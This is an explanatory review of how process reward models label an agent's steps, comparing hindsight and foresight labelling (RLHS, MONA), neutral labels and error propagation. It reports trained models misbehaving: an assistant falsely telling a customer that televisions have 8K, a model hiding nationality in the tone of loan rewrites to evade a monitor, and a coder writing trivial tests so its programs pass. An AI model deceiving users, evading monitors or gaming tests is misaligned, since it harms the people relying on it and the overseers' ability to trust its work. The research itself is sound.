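Language models don't necessarily show hindsight bias. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and asked how likely each outcome was. In one condition, the models saw only the situation. In another, Jhang told them which outcome had happened, then asked them to set that aside and estimate the probability from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would raise the estimate for the outcome that had happened. In the four model set-ups Jhang tested for this effect, knowing the outcome lowered that estimate by at least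 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

The instruction to ignore the outcome affected the models' estimates. When Jhang revealed the outcome without this instruction, estimates rose by 3.9 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 points for one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models may have overcorrected when told to ignore the outcome, but Jhang does not identify a cause and notes that the wording or earlier exposure to the public test items could have influenced the answers. An earlier study of clinical timelines, which Jhang cites, found shifts consistent with ordinary hindsight bias. Jhang's experiment asked models to estimate the probability of events, so it did not test whether they rate a decision more highly when it turns out well.

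Telling a model to avoid hindsight when it labels steps may not reliably remove hindsight's influence. The instruction can change the model's judgement without returning it to what it would have been had the model not seen the later steps. Hiding those steps is more reliable, but it removes the evidence that would expose a silent error.

### The case for hindsight: RLHS

A foresight label is unreliable when the agent can influence what the labeller expects. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in chatbots that give advice. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a customer might rate a shopping assistant at the end of the conversation, before using the product. The customer has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well, and the assistant's claims shape that prediction.

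Liang and colleagues define foresight value as the benefit the customer expects based on their beliefs after the conversation. For hindsight value, they replace those beliefs with estimates from a separate world model, which can exclude the conversation from its input. An assistant can raise foresight value by exaggerating a product's merits, but the exaggeration doesn't change the world model's estimates about the product. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), simulates the customer's decision and its consequences, without requiring a real purchase, and shows them to the evaluator before asking for feedback.

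In the main experiment, the assistant advised a customer on three products, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see the features. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and the outcomes, and two smaller Llama models served as assistants. For shopping and two similar tasks, restaurant recommendations and course advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated 1,200 test examples.

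The customer's true utility was measured separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback (RLHS), satisfaction and utility both rose, and utility ended above zero. In one conversation, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three options had. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said none did. A study with human participants also found that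 RLHS improved both utility and satisfaction.

These results are good evidence that labellers should see a step's consequences when they would otherwise depend on the agent's claims. They are weaker evidence about steps deep inside a long trajectory, because the evaluators compared whole conversations, each followed by a single decision with a clear test of success. Labelling in hindsight also fails to distinguish good decisions from lucky ones, and it can reward any method that produces a good outcome, including one the overseer would reject.

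### The case for foresight: MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on that last risk, multi-step reward hacking, which relies on several steps working together. For example, an early step might weaken a later check.

In MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, the policy no longer maximises reward over the whole task. It chooses each action to maximise only

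immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only when the overseer can see why each step is useful. Rewards from later steps never flow back to earlier ones. The overseer may consult experts or run a research project, but approval must not depend on what the action actually led to. That excludes hindsight labels, and also labels based on sampled continuations.

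In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewrite. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom the data favoured, in more positive terms than the identical finances of an English one. The monitor did not detect this, but the model's performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. With MONA, performance barely changed under the same test and was about as good as possible without using nationality.

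The researchers then made approval depend on consequences by letting a frozen model finish the task from each rewrite and using the quality of its decision as the approval score. The model in training again signalled nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to that signal. Blocking later rewards from reaching earlier steps did not prevent the signalling when the approval itself contained information about the outcome.

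A coding experiment gave a similar result. The model wrote tests and then a program to pass them, but the reward for the tests did not measure how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned a lower training reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

Responding to RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight addresses flattery within a single answer, but argue that it creates the multi-step problem. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they consider it safer to use foresight and address single-step deception by other means. MONA does not remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, which RLHS was designed to address.

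Judging steps by foresight also means missing good actions that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. They expect MONA to get less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. Forecasting errors cause further problems. In a small simulated world where an agent pushes a block into a hole, noisier forecasts meant the agent had to optimise over more future steps to perform well, which made reward hacking more likely.

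In the shopping task, the assistant's claims were unreliable, which became clear from the outcome. In the loan task, the outcome was unreliable because the agent could improve it by using information it was supposed to ignore. Hindsight is therefore safer when the outcome is a trustworthy measure and the agent's account is not, while foresight is safer when an agent can reach a good outcome by unacceptable means.

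A forecaster trained on hindsight labels, such as AEWM, doesn't remove the second danger. It never sees the consequences of the action it judges, but it has learned which kinds of action contributed to success in the past. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar risk in the loan task if the overseer relied on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the rewrite without knowing why it worked.

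## The neutral label and exploratory steps

A labeller limited to "good" and "bad" has no fair label for several steps of the sales example, even after reading the whole trajectory. In step 1, the agent guesses a column name and gets an error. Labelling this "good" would reward a failed guess as highly as a successful calculation, but labelling it "bad" would discourage the agent from trying things out in a file it has never seen. In step 4, the agent opens a file that turns out to be useless. It would learn to open every file it can find if this step were labelled "good", and to avoid looking in sensible places if it were labelled "bad".

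Step 2, which lists the columns, is clearly not bad, so with only two labels it gets the same reward as step 7, which produces the answer. If "good" only means free of error, listing the same columns a second and third time would also get full reward.

Many labelling schemes therefore add a middle label, often called neutral. They define this label differently, so a step that is neutral in one scheme can be good or bad in another.

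### Neutral steps in PRM800K

PRM800K, a 2023 dataset by Lightman and colleagues, is an early example. Its labellers marked each step of a mathematics solution as positive, neutral or negative. The paper defines neutral in two ways. In the main text, the label indicates ambiguity and may apply to a step that is subtly misleading or to a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A step that also makes progress towards the solution is positive, and all other steps are negative.

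These definitions cover different steps. A subtly misleading step is neutral under the first but arguably negative under the second, because such a step is hard to call reasonable. Restating the problem is neutral under the second, although nothing about it is ambiguous.

The labellers worked from longer instructions, which called the three labels "great", "okay" and "bad" and were closer to the appendix. A great step is correct, fits the context, takes no more than about 30 seconds to verify and is something a smart person might reasonably try. A step can still be great if its direction later fails, provided the failure was not immediately obvious, so the label depends on what could be foreseen at that step. The developers allowed this because they wanted the model to learn how to recover from such attempts. An okay step is reasonable and correct but adds nothing of substance, such as a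 repeated fact or a remark that the problem is hard.

The label for the same kind of step can also change as a solution goes on. Suppose the task is to find the last digit of 2^10000, and the solver starts listing powers of 2. The first few lines are great because they help the solver understand the problem. But the last digits repeat in a cycle of four (2, 4, 8, 6), and once the solver has enough examples to see this, each new line is still correct but only delays the observation. Labellers should then switch from great to okay, and could reasonably do so anywhere between 2^6 and 2^10.

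Labellers had to use their own judgement near these boundaries. In one published attempt to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, the second step is a proposal to split both numbers into prime factors and compare them. The labeller marked this step neutral, although it sets the direction for the rest of the solution and could have counted as great.

The instructions handled doubt separately from the neutral label. Labellers had to mark a step as bad if it was too hard to check, even if it might be correct. They could choose "unsure" when the rules did not cover a case, but rarely did. In practice, a neutral label in PRM800K is therefore better read as "correct but adds little" than as "ambiguous".

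### Middle labels for agents

In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues define three labels for the steps of agents that use tools:

- **+1:** The step is factually correct and clearly advances the task. It may use a tool correctly, supply information that meaningfully reduces uncertainty, or identify and correct an earlier error.
- **0:** The step is reasonable but has little or no effect on progress. This covers unavoidable external failures, such as a "page not found" error from a valid web address, and restatements or partial plans that add no insight. It also covers actions whose outcome is ambiguous.
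- **−1:** The step is wrong or counterproductive. It may misread a tool's output, invent evidence, break a policy or repeat a failed action without changing the approach.

The prompt given to the judging models also assigns 0 to steps whose correctness is debatable on the available evidence. Labelers following PRM800K's instructions would mark many of these steps "bad".

Fan and colleagues introduced the 0 label partly to protect exploration. But a probe that meaningfully reduces uncertainty already qualifies for +1, so the 0 label mostly protects probes that find little. In their analysis of judging errors, exploration receives 0 if it is acceptable, −1 if it is redundant, and +1 if the task requires an exhaustive search. An agent that opens twenty web pages in a row could deserve any of these labels, depending on how many pages the task requires it to check.

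Zeros are rare in the benchmark, making up 2.6% to 6.7% of steps in successful attempts and 3.9% to 10.2% in failed ones, depending on the task set. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, the annotator labelled 43.2% of command-line actions "exploratory", but that label includes many successful probes. The tasks and agents also differ, so the definitions probably explain only part of the gap.

DataPRM uses its middle score of 0.5 differently, for minor errors that trigger feedback and so give the agent a chance to correct them. Qiu and colleagues also describe the middle category as "neutral exploratory steps", although many exploratory steps contain no error. *AdaPRA* later summarises the score as "minor issues", which omits the requirement for feedback. A mislabelled chart axis, for example, is a minor issue that may never produce an error message.

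### Five classes in SCOPE-RL

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, replace the middle label with a description of what each step does. They sort the steps of mathematics and science solutions into five classes:

- **Useful:** makes a real contribution to the solution, such as choosing a strategy, applying a theorem or splitting the problem into cases
- **Mechanical:** is correct but only carries out a routine operation, such as arithmetic or expanding an expression
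- **Redundant:** is correct but repeats something already established
- **Reversion:** needlessly doubts or abandons correct earlier reasoning
- **Error:** contains a mistake that the solver does not explicitly correct

Each step receives one class. When the researchers evaluate a finished model, the judge assigns the first class that fits, in this order: reversion, error, redundant, mechanical, useful. A step that needlessly abandons correct work and also contains a mistake is therefore classed as a reversion.

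During training, a language model assigns these classes only in attempts that reach the correct answer. All other attempts receive a reward of zero, so a well-chosen probe earns nothing if the attempt later fails. For a correct attempt, the reward is

share of useful steps × penalty factors × length factor

The length factor favours shorter solutions. Each of the other four classes has a penalty factor of 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps in that class and λ is the class's weight. The weights are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant steps, 0.25 for reversions and 0.40 for errors.

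The weights affect the reward less than the number of useful steps does. Suppose an attempt has ten steps, nine of them useful. Before the length factor, the reward is 0.9 × 0.995 ≈ 0.896 if the tenth step is mechanical and 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864 if it is an error. If all ten steps were useful, it would be 1. Most of the loss comes from having one fewer useful step, whichever class that step falls into. In this example, the five classes work much like two labels, useful and not useful, with small corrections.

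### The sales steps under each scheme

The table shows how each scheme would label steps 1, 2 and 4 of the sales example. An asterisk marks a label inferred from the written rules. Only DataPRM's 0.5 for step 1 has no asterisk, because Qiu and colleagues use a wrongly guessed column name as an example of a recoverable mistake. The rows for PRM800K and SCOPE-RL are the least certain, since both schemes were designed for written solutions.

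| Scheme | Step 1: guesses a column name and gets an error | Step 2: lists the columns | Step 4: opens a file that proves useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad only | Either* | Good* | Either* |
| PRM800K | Positive or negative* | Positive* | Positive or neutral* |
| AgentProcessBench | 0 or −1* | +1* | 0* |
| AEWM | Exploratory* | Critical* | Exploratory or noisy* |
| DataPRM | 0.5 | 1* | 1 or 0.5* |
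| SCOPE-RL | Error or useful* | Useful or mechanical* | Useful or mechanical* |

Step 2 is easy to label, except in SCOPE-RL, which has no class for gathering information. Listing columns is a routine operation, but it also gives the agent new information.

Step 1 is harder to label because it is both a reasonable attempt and a mistake. PRM800K's instructions reward reasonable attempts but reject false statements, and a command that names a missing column could count as either. AgentProcessBench's allowance for trial and error supports a label of 0, but Fan and colleagues also count invalid tool calls among agents' early errors, which supports −1. In SCOPE-RL, step 1 is an error unless looking up the columns in step 2 counts as an explicit correction.

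PRM800K's instructions allow a positive label for step 4 if the file was a sensible place to look, but the appendix requires progress. DataPRM has no suitable score for opening the wrong file without any error, because a score of 1 requires a step that advances the solution directly, 0.5 requires a minor error, and 0 requires a serious flaw.

### Where neutral ends

A few written rules limit when a step can get the middle label, and the clearest concerns repetition. In AgentProcessBench, repeating a failed action without a meaningful change in parameters or strategy typically moves the label from 0 to −1. If the sales agent ran the same command again with the same wrong column name, the second attempt would get −1. The rule is less clear if the agent tries a different name each time. A second guess might count as a meaningful change, but a tenth probably should not, since the agent could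 have listed the columns instead.

PRM800K's instructions describe a similar progression. A series of steps goes from great to okay when it starts to stall, and then to bad when it goes in circles or continues a repetitive pattern that should obviously stop.

Another rule depends on why a step failed. In AgentProcessBench, a reasonable tool call that fails because of a timeout or a missing page usually gets 0, because the agent was not at fault. A false statement that nothing later relies on may also get 0, so the label covers some real mistakes as well as bad luck.

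Labellers need rules about repetition because a series of steps can waste time even when each one is acceptable. Lightman and colleagues ran into this problem in the first phase of collecting PRM800K. Labellers rated every candidate the model proposed for each step. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every candidate was negative, labellers could write a step themselves.

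Solutions built this way often got stuck in what the researchers called "endless sequences" of neutral steps, which sounded reasonable but made slow progress. Others contained negative steps that needed constant human correction. Labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions, and many of the alternatives they rated were repetitive. This phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

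In the second phase, the model wrote complete solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. Each solution already had an end, which limited how long it could stall, but the neutral label still carried no penalty for slow progress. An agent in a live environment has no prewritten ending, so it could keep taking neutral steps until it exhausts its budget.

### Counting neutral as good or bad

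Lightman and colleagues used the neutral label partly so that they could decide later whether neutral steps should count for or against a solution. They could do this because their reward model predicted the probability of each of the three labels. They tested each option with two ways of combining step scores, multiplying them and taking the lowest. For each of 500 mathematics problems, the reward model picked the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions. The table shows how often its choice was correct.

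| Treatment of neutral steps | Product of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Counted as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

Counting neutral steps as positive raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, or four problems out of 500, when solutions were scored by multiplying their step scores. It lowered accuracy by one problem when solutions were scored by their lowest step score. The researchers called the differences minor and counted neutral steps as positive in the rest of their work.

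Whether neutral counts as positive or negative can greatly change the score of a single solution. Suppose a reward model gives step 4 of the sales example a 15% chance of being positive, 75% of being neutral and 10% of being negative. The step scores 0.90 if neutral counts as positive and 0.15 if it counts as negative. If the other six steps score 0.95 each, the product of all seven scores is 0.66 in the first case and 0.11 in the second.

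These differences had little effect on the mathematics results, perhaps because the reward model had so many solutions to choose from. If it rejected a correct solution for containing too many restatements, it could often find another with fewer. With only eight long agent attempts to choose from, there may be just one correct attempt, and it may include several probes that found nothing.

The labels also mean different things. Neutral steps in PRM800K are mostly correct, so counting them as positive rarely approves a mistake. DataPRM reserves the middle score for mistakes, so counting it as good would approve them. Counting it as bad would again penalize exploration, which the score was meant to prevent.

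Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to select solutions. If the scores were used in training, a penalty on neutral steps could teach an agent to explore less.

Modest evidence from agents suggests that a middle score helps. On the data-analysis benchmark DABStep, Qiu and colleagues compared DataPRM with a version that had no middle score. When the reward model chose among eight attempts, the middle score raised accuracy from 38.00% to 39.77%, and all of the gain came from the harder tasks. The gains were smaller with four attempts (0.4 points) and sixteen (1.1 points). The comparison does not show which steps should receive the middle score.

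### Three judgements in one label

Across these schemes, a middle label can express at least three different judgements:

- **Little value:** the step is sound but contributes almost nothing, like a restatement of the problem.
- **Unknown value:** the labeller can't tell whether the step helped.
- **Recoverable mistake:** the step is wrong, but the agent can correct it and may learn from it.

Giving every neutral label the same middle score treats three kinds of step alike, though each calls for a different response in training. A step of little value might deserve a small penalty, to discourage padding. A step of unknown value may be better left out of training until there is more evidence. A recoverable mistake deserves a smaller penalty than a mistake that ruins the attempt.

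Judging a step's value to be unknown also differs from judging the step to be a restatement, because it describes the labeller's evidence rather than the step itself. Reading the rest of the trajectory may resolve the uncertainty, but it won't change whether the step is a restatement.

Combining the judgements can distort a total score. Suppose an attempt has four steps that score 0, 0, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.25. If the agent then makes four harmless syntax errors that score 0.5 each, those errors raise the average to 0.375. If 0.5 meant "unknown", the system could leave those four steps out and the average would stay at 0.25.

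None of these studies directly compares one middle label with three separate ones. SCOPE-RL provides the closest evidence. Liu and colleagues trained several versions of a model from the same checkpoint, which averaged 65.86% on four mathematics and science tests.

| Process reward | Average accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Five step classes | 66.35% | 5,815 |
| One overall score per attempt from the same judge | 63.98% | 7,277 |
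| Step classes without the four penalties | 60.86% | 5,328 |

The second row supports labelling individual steps but does not show how many classes are needed. The third row is more relevant because, without the penalties, the reward only separates useful steps from all others. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points, which suggests the distinctions among the other classes matter. But this version also removed the extra penalty on those steps, so a fairer test would give all four classes the same penalty. The full reward also improved accuracy by only half a point over the starting checkpoint, and its main benefit was that solutions became 16% shorter. The scheme has no class for steps of unknown value, and the tasks did not involve tools.

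Extra labels also give labellers more boundaries to disagree about. SCOPE-RL's five classes leave some doubt about how to label all three sales steps in the table, more steps than any other scheme there with a middle label. But a developer can merge separate labels later, and cannot split a merged label without going back to the steps. Lightman and colleagues allowed neutral labels so that they could decide later how to treat them, which is also a reason to record why a step is neutral.

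In the sales example, AgentProcessBench could give a 0 to both the failed guess in step 1 and the useless file in step 4. Separate labels would mark step 1 as a recoverable mistake and step 4 as contributing little, but they still would not show whether the file in step 4 was a sensible place to look.

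## Harm that shows later: silent errors, propagation and repair

A labeller who spots the deletion in step 3 of the sales example still has to label the steps that follow it. Step 5 averages the sales correctly, but from a table that is missing a region. Step 6 restores the rows, and step 7 produces the right answer. The labeller could follow one of three simple rules: stop at the first error, propagate the error to the steps that rely on it, or judge each step independently.

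| Step | Stop at the first error | Propagate the error | Judge independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: drops the rows | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5: averages the reduced table | No label | Wrong | Right |
| 6: restores the rows | No label | Right | Right |
| 7: recomputes and reports | No label | Right | Right |

### Stopping at the first error

In the second phase of PRM800K, labellers stopped at the first step they marked negative. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same cut-off in a test of 3,400 mathematics solutions. A model has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that every step is correct.

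Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake partly to compare step labels fairly with outcome labels. Both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its position. Labels on later steps would have given them a larger advantage. Stopping there also limits the work, because finding the first mistake takes about as much effort as checking a solution without a known answer. *ProcessBench* stops at the first error because "correct" becomes debatable after it, since a step can follow sensibly from a false premise and still be on the wrong path.

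A reward model trained on these labels learns nothing about recovery, because the labels stop at the first mistake, but it may have to score later steps when it guides an agent. Some training methods fill the gap by treating every step after the first error as wrong, so the model learns to score repairs as worthless. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that current models can detect and revise their own mistakes, so an early error need not lead to a wrong answer.

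How labellers treat failed probes also matters more under this rule. If a labeller marks the wrong column name in step 1 as an error, labelling ends there and the deletion in step 3 gets no label.

### Judging each step independently

Under independent labelling, a step is right if it makes sound use of what the agent had at that point. Step 5 counts as right because its calculation is correct. The labeller doesn't have to work out which steps rely on the deletion, and the reward model gets examples of successful repairs.

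However, the model does not learn that a mistake spoils the work built on it. Suppose the agent had never noticed the missing region and had reported the averages from step 5. The labels would mark the deletion as wrong but the report as right, so a search guided by them would be unlikely to abandon the attempt.

Independent labels also don't distinguish a quick repair from a slow one. If the agent runs twenty sound calculations on the reduced table before it restores the rows, they all count as right, whereas propagation would mark them wrong.

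### AgentProcessBench's propagation rule

Fan and colleagues word their error-propagation rule in two ways. In the main text of their paper, every later step that depends on a mistake, or is causally related to it, gets −1 until the agent does one of two things:

- explicitly corrects the error
- moves to a new subtask that is independent of it

The prompt for judging models is stricter. Any step labelled −1 triggers a "cumulative penalty", and all later steps in the same workflow should also get −1 unless one of two exceptions holds:

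- the agent explicitly acknowledges and corrects the mistake
- the agent produces a step that no longer depends on the wrong assumption and effectively resumes progress towards the task

A wrong statement that nothing later relies on may get 0 instead of −1, in which case it triggers no penalty.

The two wordings give different labels for step 4 of the sales example, where the agent opens a useless file after deleting the rows. Under the main text, the step keeps its 0 because opening the file doesn't depend on the reduced table. Under the prompt, it gets −1 because it follows a mistake in the same workflow and doesn't resume progress. A labeller who can't tell whether a step depends on a mistake therefore has a reason not to penalise it under the main text, but a reason to penalise it under the prompt.

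Under either wording, step 5 is wrong because it uses the reduced table. A reward model can learn from this that a step with sound arithmetic is still bad if it uses bad data, and that steps after a repair can get good labels again.

The labeller now has to decide which later steps depend on the deletion. That is easy for step 5, but it would take judgement if the agent had also written a function to format the final report. The agent would have tested the function on the reduced table, though it would work just as well on the full one. Fan and colleagues introduced the rule to reduce ambiguity and report high agreement between annotators, but they did not measure agreement without the rule.

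Propagation also makes the share of wrong steps depend on how long an agent continues after a mistake. An agent that first errs in its third step and gives up after the fourth has at most two wrong steps. If it builds on the mistake through step 20, it has eighteen. Fan and colleagues found that the smallest of their five agents, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks.

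### The airline case

The conversation with the supposed Gold member shows how a disagreement about one step can spread to others. The table gives the labels from step 7 onward, starting with the agent's unverified offer. The even-numbered steps belong to the passenger and the tools.

| Step | What the agent does | Annotators | Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Offers $50 to the passenger "as a Gold member" | −1 | +1 | −1 |
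| 9 | Looks up the passenger's record | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 11 | Points out the regular membership and asks for proof | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 13 | Transfers the passenger to a human | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | Announces the transfer | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Step 9 only queries the database, so the agent does not acknowledge a mistake there. The step's +1 makes sense under the other exception, because the query no longer depends on the assumption that the passenger is a Gold member.

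Step 11 is harder to label. GPT-5.2 objected that the agent said $50 was allowed without confirming eligibility or changing the booking. Fan and colleagues consider this a misreading of a request for details as a promise to pay. The agent did say that payment would follow only after a change or cancellation, which answers the part of the objection about the booking. But it repeated the $50 policy without saying whether regular members qualify, so a strict labeller could argue that part of the original mistake remained.

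GPT-5.2 then faulted the transfer in step 13 as unnecessary, partly because the passenger had not explicitly requested a human, although the passenger had asked the agent to escalate the complaint. It judged that the announcement in step 15 followed procedure but marked it wrong because it depended on the transfer. GPT-5.2 applied propagation faithfully but from a doubtful starting point, so one disputed judgement led to two wrong labels. It also marked the overall result as a failure, while the annotators marked it as a success.

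Gemini had the opposite problem. It missed the mistake in step 7, so it had nothing to propagate.

### Labelling beyond the first error

Repairs became common in mathematics once models began writing long solutions in which they check and revise their work. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing reward models could handle these repairs. They collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without mistakes and one with mistakes that the solver later repaired. The table shows how often each reward model judged the solutions correct.

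| Reward model | No mistakes | Repaired mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model label every step under two rules. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on a mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new approach that contains no error. The last step also has to match the known answer. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's judgements, against 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's.

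In one of the labelled solutions, the solver has to find which of five runners was second fastest. In step 5, it divides Briana's time by her distance instead of her distance by her time, and gets a speed of 0.625 when the right figure is 1.6. In step 6, it ranks the runners and wrongly puts Carla second. It tries to check the result in steps 7 and 8 but repeats the wrong figure. It finds the mistake in step 9 and confirms the right answer in steps 10 and 11. Steps 5 to 8 are therefore wrong and the others right. A labeller who stopped at the first error would have discarded the last six of the eleven steps, including the repair and the two failed checks, which are useful examples because they look like repairs.

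Yang and colleagues trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 million samples labelled in this way. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, it chose a correct solution from 64 candidates 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best existing model. Its F1 score for judging individual steps was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the next best model. The step test favours the new model because o1 helped label both the test and the training data.

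In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues tested the labelling rule more directly by training three models. The first was trained on all steps, and the second on the same solutions cut off at the first error. The third was also trained only on steps up to the first error, but with extra solutions to equalise the number of labels. The table shows how often each model chose a correct solution on MATH500.

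| Candidates per problem | Up to the first error | Up to the first error, extra solutions | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.4% | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| 16 | 77.4% | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| 32 | 77.6% | 79.2% | 78.6% |
| 64 | 78.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |

Labelling all steps beat the cut-off version every time, but the advantage largely disappeared once both models had the same number of labels. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, the all-steps model still led, 23.3% to 16.7% with 64 candidates, a difference of only two problems out of 30. The main proven benefit of labelling all steps is therefore that each solution yields more labels. The experiment provides less evidence about recovery, because it tested how well the models chose between finished solutions, not how well they scored repairs.

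Gan and colleagues build recovery into the reward model itself. For each step, their model estimates a break probability, which is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability, which is the chance that it fixes reasoning that already contains one. If p is the probability that the reasoning has no unresolved error, each step updates it as follows:

new p = p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair

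Suppose p is 0.95 before the sales agent deletes the rows, and the deletion has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0. Then p falls to 0.19. If the next two steps change nothing and step 6 has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0, p rises to 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 0.92.

The training data combined a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. Because PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, the model has to learn about repairs mainly from outcomes. A correct answer normally lowers the model's break probabilities and raises its repair probabilities, so the outcome alone can't show whether the solver repaired a mistake or never made one.

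Gan and colleagues' reward model beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% when guiding a beam search and 2.1% when supplying rewards for training. It uses a newer base model, which may account for some of the difference. The model keeps a single estimate for the whole attempt. This suits a proof, but if an agent is working on two unrelated subtasks, an unresolved error in one would lower the score of sound work on the other. Fan and colleagues' exception for independent subtasks avoids this.

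### First errors and decisive errors

The first mistake in a failed attempt is not always the one that caused the failure. Suppose again that the sales agent had reported the averages from step 5. A strict labeller might call the wrong column name in step 1 the first error, but correcting it would still have left the answer wrong, whereas keeping the rows in step 3 would have made it correct.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action, while keeping the earlier steps and letting the later ones adjust, turns failure into success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. In the failed sales attempt, step 5 might also qualify, because counting the regions there would have exposed the problem, but only step 3 is labelled, so the label doesn't record the missed chance to catch the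 mistake at step 5.

The definition is less precise than it looks, because the later steps are meant to adjust "to ensure correctness". If the agent does everything right from then on, correcting its first mistake will nearly always lead to success, so the first error counts as the decisive one. To distinguish the two, a labeller has to imagine an agent that avoids one mistake but otherwise behaves much as before.

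People find it difficult to identify the decisive step in a failure. The Who&When dataset, which Zhang and colleagues built on this definition, covers 184 failures by systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion. The best automatic method identified the decisive step in 14.2% of cases, but it was tested with models available in early 2025, so this figure may understate what current models can do.

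### Crediting everything before the first error

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the position of the first error to train agents that operate desktop software. A judging model examines screenshots of the whole attempt. If the attempt failed, every action before the first error becomes a good example, the wrong action becomes a bad one, and later actions get no label. If the attempt succeeded but included redundant steps, only the actions before the first redundant one count as good.

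This rule would mislabel the successful sales attempt, in which step 4 was redundant because the second file was useless. If the judge found no earlier redundancy, it would label steps 1 to 3 as good, including the deletion, and leave the repair unlabelled. In the failed version, a judge that noticed the problem only when a region was missing from the averages would mark step 5 as the error, and the agent would learn to repeat step 3.

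The rule works better when mistakes are visible immediately, as many wrong clicks are. Sun and colleagues raised their agent's success rate from 11.3% to 34.5% across five desktop applications, on tasks that take a person fewer than 20 steps. In a separate test on the code editor VS Code, training on good actions alone gave a success rate of 34.8%. Adding a penalty for wrong actions raised it to 37.7%, but making the penalty two and a half times as heavy lowered it to 26.1%.

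These results don't show that the judge usually found the right step. The judge learned from judgements written by GPT-4o, and Sun and colleagues kept those whose overall verdict matched whether the attempt had succeeded, so they could have kept some that identified the wrong action as the mistake.

### DataPRM: looking for silent errors by running code

The three rules so far all require someone to notice the mistake. If nobody notices that step 3 removed a region, steps 3 and 5 both count as right.

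Qiu and colleagues tested three general-purpose reward models on part of DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. When they used the models to choose among several attempts, none did better than majority voting, which picks the most common answer. The models penalised recoverable failures and missed silent errors.

DataPRM, the 4-billion-parameter reward model that Qiu and colleagues built in response, can run checks before it scores a step. It reads the task history, the latest step and its result, and its own earlier scores and explanations. It can then write code, run it on the agent's files, read the output and run more. It can also send questions about documents and images to other models. After step 3 of the sales example, it could count the regions before and after the deletion.

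It then scores the step 1, 0.5 or 0. A score of 0.5 is for minor errors that trigger feedback, and 0 is for a fundamental flaw or fabrication that makes recovery impossible.

Qiu and colleagues created more than 7,000 training examples. They had a large Qwen model attempt each task four times and kept the attempts only when the answers were not all the same. The Qwen model first labelled the steps and described the errors. Human experts checked the resulting error categories, which DeepSeek-V3.2 then used as examples when it assigned the final labels.

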